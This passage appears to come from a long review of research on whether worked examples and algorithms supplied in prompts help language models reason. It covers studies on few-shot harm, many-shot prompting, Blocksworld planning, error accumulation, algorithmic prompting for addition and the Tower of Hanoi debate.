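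Part of the harm to stronger models comes from the style of the examples. Mathstral-7B, a 2024 model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K with no examples, at most 74.2% with solutions written by people as examples, and between 81.6% and 83.6% with its own earlier solutions. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating somebody else's format distracts the model from the problem. *TEMPER* (2026) found a similar loss on GSM8K across open models trained to follow instructions, which averaged 74.9% with worked examples and 80.9% without. It suggests that simple examples may constrain how the models reason.

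### Good examples that hurt reasoning models

Most of these examples were short solutions written with weaker models in mind, so stronger models might benefit from better examples. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this idea with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. For each test problem, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the closest matches and put those in the prompt. The tests were AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

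All five open reasoning models tested got worse when given worked examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. Scores fell even for the two models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which were in the same style as the examples.

To look for the cause, the researchers split the process into two stages. Call the question *x*, the model's reasoning trace *z*, its final answer *y* and the set of worked examples *D*. Then

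*p*(*z*, *y* | *x*, *D*) = *p*(*z* | *x*, *D*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular trace after reading the question and the examples. The second is the probability that it then gives a particular answer. Both depend on the examples, *D*, so a misleading example can lead the model to reason badly or to give a wrong answer after sound reasoning.

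They describe two ways this goes wrong. First, a model may copy from a problem that only looks similar. One test problem was to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The worked example also used the digits 1 to 8, but the goal was to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The model copied this step and stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

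The copied claim is true here, because the digits add up to 36 and the rule for divisibility by 11 allows only a split of 18 and 18. The model should have derived this from the rule, and it also had to make the last digit even. This case is better evidence that models copy than that copying leads to wrong answers.

A model may also miss the strategy that the example demonstrates. Another test problem asked how to choose chairs from a row of sixteen so that no chosen chair has a chosen chair on both sides. Chairs 1 and 2 can both be chosen, but 1, 2 and 3 cannot. The example had a rule about neighboring pairs, and its solution listed them all, A–B, B–C and so on, to show exactly what the rule forbade. The same method would have given the model a list of forbidden triples, starting with 1–2–3 and 2–3–4. Instead, the model skipped the listing and wrongly applied the example's rule, assuming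 that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent.

Case studies like these can't show how often each failure happens. The length of the examples may also contribute to the failures. The worked traces for AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens, roughly 40 times as long as the question the model had to answer, and Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such long prompts may confuse a model.

Worked examples can also do harm outside AIME and without long traces. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning by changing the rules of everyday situations, found that examples lowered the accuracy of nearly all the models it tried. DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 100% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to 100%, so the effect varies by model.

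### Hiding the worked solution

If examples can mislead a model both when it writes its reasoning and when it answers, one remedy is to remove them before it answers. Wang, Liang and colleagues let the model write its reasoning with one example in view, then deleted the example and asked for an answer based only on the question and the reasoning, replacing *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*) with *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-example prompting but lower than with no example, presumably because the example had already affected the reasoning.

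Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, also protects the reasoning stage. The model first compares the two questions without solving the new one. It then reads the example's solution and uses the comparison to write down which strategies should also work for the new question. Finally, it solves the new question using those notes, with the worked solution hidden. For the chairs, a useful note might be to list every forbidden combination before counting. In an extended version, Insight-to-Solve+, the model also looks for errors in its reasoning and revises it up to three times.

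The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. The last two columns show a simpler way to use extra computation, which is to solve each problem 3 or 32 times without examples and take the most common answer.

| Model | No example | Insight-to-Solve | Insight-to-Solve+ | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
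| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |

On GPQA, Insight-to-Solve+ raised these three models' scores by 3.4 to 3.9 points. On AIME, the basic method also raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 48%, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained only 2.7 points.

The method clearly turns a loss into a gain, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the example. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the basic method's 4-point gain for the 14-billion-parameter model amounts to about one more correct answer per run. The same model did better than the basic method, reaching 56.7%, when it criticized and revised its own work without an example. Voting over 32 attempts also beat the extended version for all three models on AIME, though not always on GPQA.

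### Prompts with a hundred examples

Models can now read very long prompts, so a user can supply dozens of worked examples instead of a few. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested up to 128 examples, using the solutions that came with each dataset. Models without a reasoning mode gave unstable results and often got worse as the number of examples grew. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B improved steadily on mathematics.

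This doesn't necessarily contradict the harm that Wang, Liang and colleagues found, because Chung and colleagues mostly compare many examples with fewer. A score that rises with more examples doesn't show that examples are better than none. Chung and colleagues also found that choosing the most similar problems as examples made results worse on reasoning tasks. Problems that look alike can need different methods. Wang, Liang and colleagues chose their examples by similarity, so the close matches may have caused some of the harm.

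Some models also improved less steadily than others. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B scored about 66% with 16 examples, 65% with 64 and 73% with 128. Its score on questions about detective stories fell from 76% with 16 examples to 73% with 128. GPT-5.2, a newer model, stayed at about 76% on geometry but rose from 81% to 86% on the detective stories.

Chung and colleagues tested whether the solution steps matter by keeping every geometry question and answer but giving all the examples the same solution, copied from the first one. With 16 examples, this did not lower accuracy. With 128, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B. They take this as evidence that the models learn procedures from the examples.

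The drop suggests that the steps matter, but not very much. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.4 points with the right solutions and by 8.1 points when nearly all the solutions belonged to a different problem. Changing the order of the examples can affect the score as much as that drop. With the same 128 examples, Qwen3-14B scored 74.3% when each example led smoothly into the next and 71.8% when the order changed direction abruptly. With 16 examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with the smooth order and 72.7% with the abrupt one.

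The models in this study generally did best with examples they had written themselves, even when some of those examples had wrong answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models, which handled unfamiliar solution styles better. This fits the results for Mathstral and suggests that a correct solution is not necessarily a useful example.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested that idea by adding irrelevant details to the problems in their examples, such as the marbles' weight in a problem about counting them. The solutions and answers stayed correct, but accuracy on ordinary problems could fall substantially, especially for smaller models and harder problems. They tested several generations of open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 from 2026.

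### Tasks a model cannot already know

Nearly all of these experiments use school mathematics or similar problems, which models have been trained on extensively. An example adds little if the model can already use the method. Wang, Min and colleagues made this point in 2022 and called for tests on tasks where models have less prior knowledge.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It arranges fruit names on an invented graph that the model must infer from the prompt, then asks for the name two steps to the right. The prompt allowed no written reasoning, and the models' reasoning settings were off or low. Stronger models still improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32. Recent models also did clearly better than in a control with a shuffled path through the graph, so they weren't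 just ruling out wrong answers.

Current models can therefore learn from examples what an unfamiliar task requires. But the examples here gave only answers, so the models had to infer the rule, and the result doesn't show whether they would have followed a written procedure.

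## Whether examples in a prompt carry over to larger and more general problems

A worked example solves one small problem, but its writer hopes the model will apply the same procedure to larger and more varied ones. Stechly and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, using a puzzle about stacking blocks. Those models are now outdated, but the design is still useful because it varies the size of the problems and the generality of the examples separately.

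### Five prompts for stacking blocks

The puzzle, Blocksworld, is a standard test for planning programs. Blocks stand on a table or on top of one another, and a hand can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it. The solver gets a starting arrangement and a goal, and has to list the moves that lead from one to the other. A simple procedure that always works is to put every block on the table and then build each stack from the bottom up.

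The study used five prompts, from the most general to the most specific:

- The step-by-step cue adds "let's think step by step" and shows no examples. It fits any problem.
- The progression proof explains what makes a plan valid. For every move in its examples, it writes out the arrangement before the move, why the rules allow the move, and the arrangement afterwards. It fits any planning problem in the same formal language.
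- The universal algorithm takes all the stacks apart and rebuilds them. It fits any Blocksworld problem.
- The stacking prompt fits only table-to-stack problems, where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- The alphabetical prompt fits only table-to-stack problems whose goal puts the blocks in alphabetical order, so the model can simply continue the alphabet.

In one of the stacking prompt's examples, the goal is to have A on C and B on A. The solution checks each block in turn, finds that C is the only one that doesn't need to be on top of anything, and leaves it where it is. It then puts A on C and B on A. The same procedure would work for any number of blocks.

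The researchers first tested each prompt on the class of problems it fits. Worked examples helped a lot only on the narrowest classes, and accuracy fell sharply when problems had more than a few blocks. This comparison is hard to interpret because the more general prompts were also tested on harder problems, so the researchers then tried all the prompts except the alphabetical one on the same 261 table-to-stack problems. The goals had 3 to 20 blocks, while the examples in the stacking prompt had 2 and 3.

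| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Step-by-step cue | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Answer-only examples from all of Blocksworld | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Answer-only table-to-stack examples | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

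Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt comes close to GPT-4's improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%, but their table contradicts this. The universal algorithm, which covers every Blocksworld problem, gave GPT-4 about 86% of that improvement and GPT-4-Turbo about 84% of its smaller improvement. With Claude 3 Opus, it beat the stacking prompt by more than 12 percentage points.

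The progression proof is general and it failed, but its generality may not be the reason. Its examples show that each move is legal without showing how to choose the next one. The universal algorithm and the stacking prompt both include a way to choose, in nearly the same words: find the block that belongs at the bottom, then work upwards. The universal algorithm also includes instructions for taking stacks apart, which these problems never need, and the models handled the extra instructions. A fairer conclusion is that the examples helped when they contained a usable method for the problem.

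GPT-4 almost always failed when it got only the question, and neither the cue nor answer-only examples helped much. It needed examples that showed the method, which is fairly good evidence that these examples did more than draw out a habit the model already had.

It is less clear how far the method carried over to taller stacks. Accuracy fell with every prompt as the stacks grew, and the researchers stress that no prompt gave robust results across sizes. But if the 261 problems were spread evenly over the 18 sizes, only about 6% would have had three blocks, so to reach 59.3%, GPT-4 would have had to build many stacks taller than any in its examples. That would be some length generalization, though much less than one would expect from a person who had understood the procedure.

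Sampling five answers to each question and choosing the most common plan did not fix the problem. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy dropped from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus improved slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. For most questions, all five plans were different, so the choice among them was random.

### Letters, coins and one-digit sums

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on larger versions they built of three simpler tasks. The letter-joining lists had up to 20 words, and the main coin-flip problems had up to 28 people. The arithmetic problems were nested expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + (1))), with up to 29 operations, and every intermediate result was a whole number from 1 to 9. The worked examples had at most three words, people or operations.

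| Task | Question only | Step-by-step cue | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Last letter of each word | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Last vowel of each word | 5.8% | not tested | 27.0% |
| First letter of word 1, second of word 2, and so on | 1.8% | not tested | 26.0% |
| Arithmetic | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| Arithmetic, with a reminder that all results have one digit | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

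On letters and ordinary arithmetic, the examples did no better than the cue, so most of the gain probably came from getting the model to write steps at all. Examples with deliberately incorrect steps also worked nearly as well as correct ones on coins (96.8%) and last letters (48.2%). The exception is the last row, where the prompt included the one-digit reminder. There, the cue didn't help, but worked examples raised accuracy by almost 24 points.

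The coin-flip examples carried over well to larger problems. Accuracy was perfect for one to four people and stayed above 90% until there were 31 people, about ten times as many as in the longest example. Stechly and colleagues give this result little weight because the task requires little more than counting. Still, the model clearly continued a procedure, though an easy one, far beyond its examples.

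On long lists of words, accuracy fell to the level of answering directly. The answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. The researchers take this as a sign that the examples changed the style of the output without teaching a procedure. But a model that followed the procedure and made one or two mistakes would also produce mostly the right letters, so this is weak evidence for their interpretation.

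One printed response shows a more basic failure. Given "Analy Daniel", the model had to take the first letter of "Analy" and the second letter of "Daniel", which gives "aa". It found both letters correctly, but then returned to "Analy" for a third letter and to "Daniel" for a fourth, and continued until it had written "aaaiye". The examples in its prompt had one and two words and stopped in the right place, but the model hadn't learned from them when to stop.

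### How small errors add up

Failures on long problems may also come from occasional slips in a procedure that the model does know. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, worked out this explanation mathematically. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

*p*(all *n* steps correct) = *p*^*n*

With *p* = 0.98, a model finishes 10 steps without an error 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 13% of the time.

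They also allowed for lucky recoveries, where a later mistake happens to bring the model back to the right value. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, *c* the largest chance of recovering from one, and *s*ₙ the chance of being right after *n* steps. The model is right after step *n* either because it was right before and made no error, or because it was wrong before and recovered, so

*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

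For long problems, this upper limit on accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). If errors occur 2% of the time and recoveries at most 1% of the time, the limit approaches one third. Neither formula describes a model that deliberately checks its work, because such a model's chance of recovering could be much higher.

Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a graph in which every value points to the values computed from it. This let them separate local errors, where the model miscalculates from correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it calculates correctly from a wrong input. When GPT-4 imitated worked examples of multiplication and similar tasks, propagation errors were usually more common.

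Dziri and colleagues argued that accumulating errors only partly explained the failures. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on written working for multiplication and other tasks. It was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. It failed in the same way when trained on about 1.8 million multiplications without the working. The model's correct answers also tended to involve partial calculations that had appeared often in its training data. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size it hadn't trained on, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the working. The researchers concluded that the models matched pieces of familiar solutions and did not apply a general method.

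Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out accumulating errors as the cause of the failures. They gave five models, including GPT-4-Turbo and the much smaller Llama3-8b, all 118 one-digit arithmetic problems with a whole-number result from 1 to 9 (36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions). Every model answered all of them correctly. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the algorithm from the examples, because they still failed on long expressions.

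This rules out the explanation that the models couldn't do one-digit arithmetic, but errors could still accumulate over a long expression. At each step, the model also has to find the innermost brackets, copy the rest of the expression correctly and put the new number in the right place. A mistake in any of these would make the answer wrong. A calculation may also be easier on its own than after several hundred tokens of working.

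Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the same pattern on a task with almost nothing to learn. They gave the model a list of common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half its runs were still error-free. A model can therefore fail on a long problem even when the prompt supplies the whole plan and each step is easy.

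The same experiments show that *p*^*n* is too simple, because it assumes that *p* stays constant, and the models' accuracy per turn fell over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. This is probably because a language model continues the text it is given, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more mistakes.

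Reasoning models did not have this weakness. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations: reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a plausible continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh.

They then measured how many additions a model could do in a single response while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried could do no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps.

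The formula also explains why such a large jump needs only a small improvement per step. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If every step must be correct and errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of problem it can solve half the time from 69 steps to 693. A model that seems unable to generalize to long problems may therefore only be slightly too unreliable at each step.

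### Proofs with new shapes and new rules

Proofs can test whether a model combines steps in ways its examples didn't, which block stacking and sums can't do because they repeat one kind of step. In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*, Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated logic problems about invented categories and put worked proofs in the prompt. They tested FLAN-T5, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM on new proofs that could be deeper, with a longer chain of deductions, or wider, with more premises used in one deduction. The new proofs could also mix several rules or need a rule that no example used.

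The models could often combine rules that the examples had shown only one at a time, and in some cases these simple examples worked better than examples that combined rules. The models also applied some rules that the prompt never demonstrated. However, they had difficulty with longer proofs, and they needed explicit examples for proof by cases and proof by contradiction, which both require assuming something temporarily and seeing what follows.

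Transfer here was therefore selective. The models could use some rules that the examples left out, presumably because those rules were familiar from pretraining. This shows that examples don't restrict a model to the rules they demonstrate, but not that the examples taught the missing rules.

Researchers generate such problems partly because the most capable models have already seen much of the available test material in training, as Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2024) note in *MathGAP*. Newer models can find proofs without copying the shape of an example. On one problem in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the theorem-proving program Vampire produced a proof by contradiction, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all found the same shorter, direct proof. Results varied between versions even on this one problem, as GPT-5.1's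 proof was correct but long and convoluted.

### Reasoning models on the same puzzle

The Arizona State group returned to Blocksworld within a week of o1-preview's release. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested the model, without examples, on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 97.8%, while the best earlier model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6%. On 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved 23.6%, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 moves. The researchers noted that it seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its scores.

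They also disguised the puzzle by giving the blocks' properties and moves unrelated names while keeping the rules the same. Accuracy fell to 52.8%, and to 37.3% when the names were random strings. Adding one example to the prompt for the first disguised version lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 41.6%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), the fuller study, found a similar drop on a delivery puzzle, from 94% with ordinary names to 52% with random ones. If o1-preview had reliably applied an abstract procedure, the names should have made little difference.

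Valmeekam and colleagues also tested the model on 100 small problems that they had made unsolvable by adding a condition. The model recognized that no plan would work in only 27 cases. In 54 it wrote a complete plan, which was necessarily wrong, and in the other 19 it returned only a dot or an empty plan.

Later models have mostly overcome these limits on small problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four sets of planning problems from the same collection, including disguised block stacking. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied widely between sets. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than inside the paper's planning system, which solved every problem in three of the sets.

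Much larger problems better show how far the failures persist. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 45 newly generated Blocksworld problems with between 5 and 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The table shows how many problems each model solved with ordinary names and with random strings in their place. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program, had half an hour per problem.

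| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |

Across eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 out of 360 and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the names were replaced with random ones, so the renaming that had removed most of o1-preview's accuracy now made little difference. One reason may be that Gemini could still recognize some of the puzzles. Its reasoning traces regularly identified Blocksworld from the structure of the rules alone. But they never identified four of the other puzzles, and on those Gemini solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names.

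Larger problems still cause failures, even though the remaining problems require no ingenuity. Putting every block on the table and rebuilding takes at most four moves per block, or about 1,900 moves for 477 blocks. A model that followed this procedure without error would solve all 45 problems, but the best result is 39. Scorpion Maidu also fails on many of them because it searches for a plan with general methods instead of using this procedure.

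Gemini's traces often contain exactly this procedure, which Stechly and colleagues had spelled out in their universal algorithm prompt. Gemini's prompt did not include it. That prompt contained two solved problems from other puzzles, with plans but no reasoning, and a checklist mainly about the plan's format and validity. Gemini must have learned the procedure in training or worked it out itself.

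These results show that reasoning models can carry out a procedure at a scale that was out of reach in 2024, but not that they learn procedures from examples any better than GPT-4 did. None of these later studies repeats the comparison of five prompts. Repeating it on Blocksworld would no longer reveal much, because the strongest models can already do what the examples would teach. This is one reason some researchers train small models from scratch.

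## Giving the model the whole algorithm

A model can fail on a long problem because it has the wrong procedure or because it makes mistakes carrying out the right one. Putting the complete procedure in the prompt is one way to tell these apart. If the model still fails, the cause can't be that it had to guess the rules.

### Examples that leave nothing to guess

Ordinary worked examples leave many rules and intermediate steps unstated. In 182 + 376, adding 2 and 6 gives no carry, and adding 8 and 7 gives a carry of 1. The rule is to carry 1 when a column adds up to 10 or more, but this example also fits other rules, such as always carrying from the second column. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) removed the ambiguity by stating each rule and writing out every intermediate value, which the paper calls algorithmic prompting.

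In that style, the solution starts by counting digits. Both numbers have three, so there will be three steps. It then writes each number as a list and works from the right:

| Step | Digits left | Sum of last digits and carry | New carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,8,2 and 3,7,6 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 8 is less than 10, so 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,8 and 3,7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, write 5 | 15 is at least 10, so 1 | 5,8 |
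| 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 5 is less than 10, so 0 | 5,5,8 |

No digits are left and the carry is 0, so the answer is 558. Because every step copies out the remaining digits, the model always takes the last digit in a list and never has to find, say, the seventh digit from the right. Accuracy on long numbers fell when Zhou and colleagues removed these copied digits, and also when they left out the steps that calculate the carry.

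The prompt contained three examples whose answers had at most five digits. With this prompt, Codex scored 90.5% on additions with 19-digit answers, compared with 9.5% for the best ordinary prompt. The table gives the results for all four tasks. The parity task is to decide whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

| Task | Longest example | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Comparison |
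|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% (answer-only examples) |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% (answer-only examples) |
| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% (ordinary worked examples) |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% (guessing) |

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Codex wrote the steps in the ordinary worked examples, after the cue "let's think step by step", so a person could have written better ones. The multiplication problems were also only one digit longer than the examples. But the addition result clearly shows length generalization. The prompt's extra length doesn't seem to explain the gains, because filling the same space with answer-only examples didn't help on a mixture of additions and subtractions.

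Codex also seems to have followed the procedure it was shown. Whenever its final answer to an addition was right, all its intermediate steps were right too. When Zhou and colleagues put the same kind of error into every step of the examples, accuracy fell to almost zero, whereas ordinary worked examples had kept most of their benefit even with invalid reasoning. The errors may have confused Codex instead of teaching it a faulty procedure, but it clearly wasn't ignoring the examples and using the addition it already knew.

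Most of the remaining mistakes were in copying. Codex never added two digits wrongly, even in the problems it failed. In 54% of those problems, it miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. Most errors came early, when the lists were longest. So a model can do one-digit arithmetic perfectly and still fail because small errors accumulate, contrary to what Stechly and colleagues argued.

Some reasoning models still had trouble with long additions three years later. *Beyond Single-Task* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 32% for QwQ-32B on 30-digit additions. The paper's own 32-billion-parameter model scored 95% after fine-tuning on additions of one to five digits.

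### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known negative result comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

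In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly far below their output limit.

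The researchers then added the algorithm to the prompt as short recursive pseudocode. They expected this to help, since following a method should take much less work than finding one. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

A much weaker model succeeded at addition with the algorithm in its prompt, but that prompt showed every intermediate value, while the Tower of Hanoi pseudocode gave only the rule. Zhou and colleagues also tried instructions without examples, and accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. On large puzzles, the reasoning models reportedly skipped to the list of moves without writing out where the disks were after each one. They then had to reconstruct the position from all the earlier moves, whereas Codex could read the current state of its addition from the line above. This may explain much of the difference in results, though testing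 it directly would require a Tower of Hanoi prompt that shows the pegs after every move.

The collapse is also steeper than a constant error rate per move would produce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95% accuracy, a constant error rate would let it solve eight disks about 66% of the time, but its accuracy there was close to zero, so it must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew. In one comparison, its first wrong move came after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve.

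### Objections to the result

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the models had run out of room. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the solution takes

*T*(*n*) ≈ 10 × (2^*n* − 1)

tokens, plus some overhead. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out puzzles with more than 12 or 13 disks. That is well above the point of collapse, as Lawsen acknowledges, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. The reply suggests instead that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

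If a model stopped early because it ran out of space, its list of moves would be correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves long before the end, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Running out of space therefore doesn't explain the failures at these sizes. The researchers did drop puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

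Another objection was that random sampling makes an error almost inevitable in a long answer. The researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always took its most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause. Errors could still have accumulated, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

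Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The mistake was serious, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

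Critics also pointed out that models had probably seen the Tower of Hanoi algorithm many times in training, so the pseudocode gave them no new information, which is a good explanation of why it didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues answered with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm is a search that tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move to make, so a model following it still has to find the solution, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when a model receives an unfamiliar set of fixed steps.

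A model that knows the algorithm and still makes illegal moves is failing to carry it out. Lawsen tested knowledge of the algorithm separately from execution by asking models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a small number of trials. The program contains the procedure in a few lines, and the computer running it carries out all 32,767 moves. This is good evidence that the models could state the procedure, but it doesn't show whether they could have executed it themselves.

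People disagree about whether executing an algorithm counts as reasoning. Sean Goedecke, quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that the puzzles require "computer-like algorithm-following" more than the reasoning that mathematics needs. Tal Linzen of New York University, whose group found results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not that is called reasoning.

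All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The article gives no figures for his claim. Results on other tasks make it plausible, since GPT-5 could usually keep a running total correct for more steps than ten disks require. Even Kambhampati, who doubts that models learn algorithms, says newer ones seem to have pushed the limit further, though unevenly.

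### Ninety-five steps of arithmetic

A puzzle solution leaves some doubt about whether the model understood the method. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, removed most of that doubt by writing down every operation. Each problem supplies two numbers, *x* and *y*, and a list of steps. Here is one of their five-step procedures, with *x* = 8 and *y* = 7:

| Step | Instruction | Value |
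|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = *x*, S2 = *y* | 8 and 7 |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The model sees the instructions without the values and has to return S7. Step 4 isn't needed for the answer, and step 5 has to go back past it to use S5. The researchers call this look-back, and they varied how far back a step could go.

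The study used 55,000 generated problems with 5 to 95 steps, different operations, and both whole and decimal numbers. It tested 15 open models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi-K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. It did not test any commercial frontier models.

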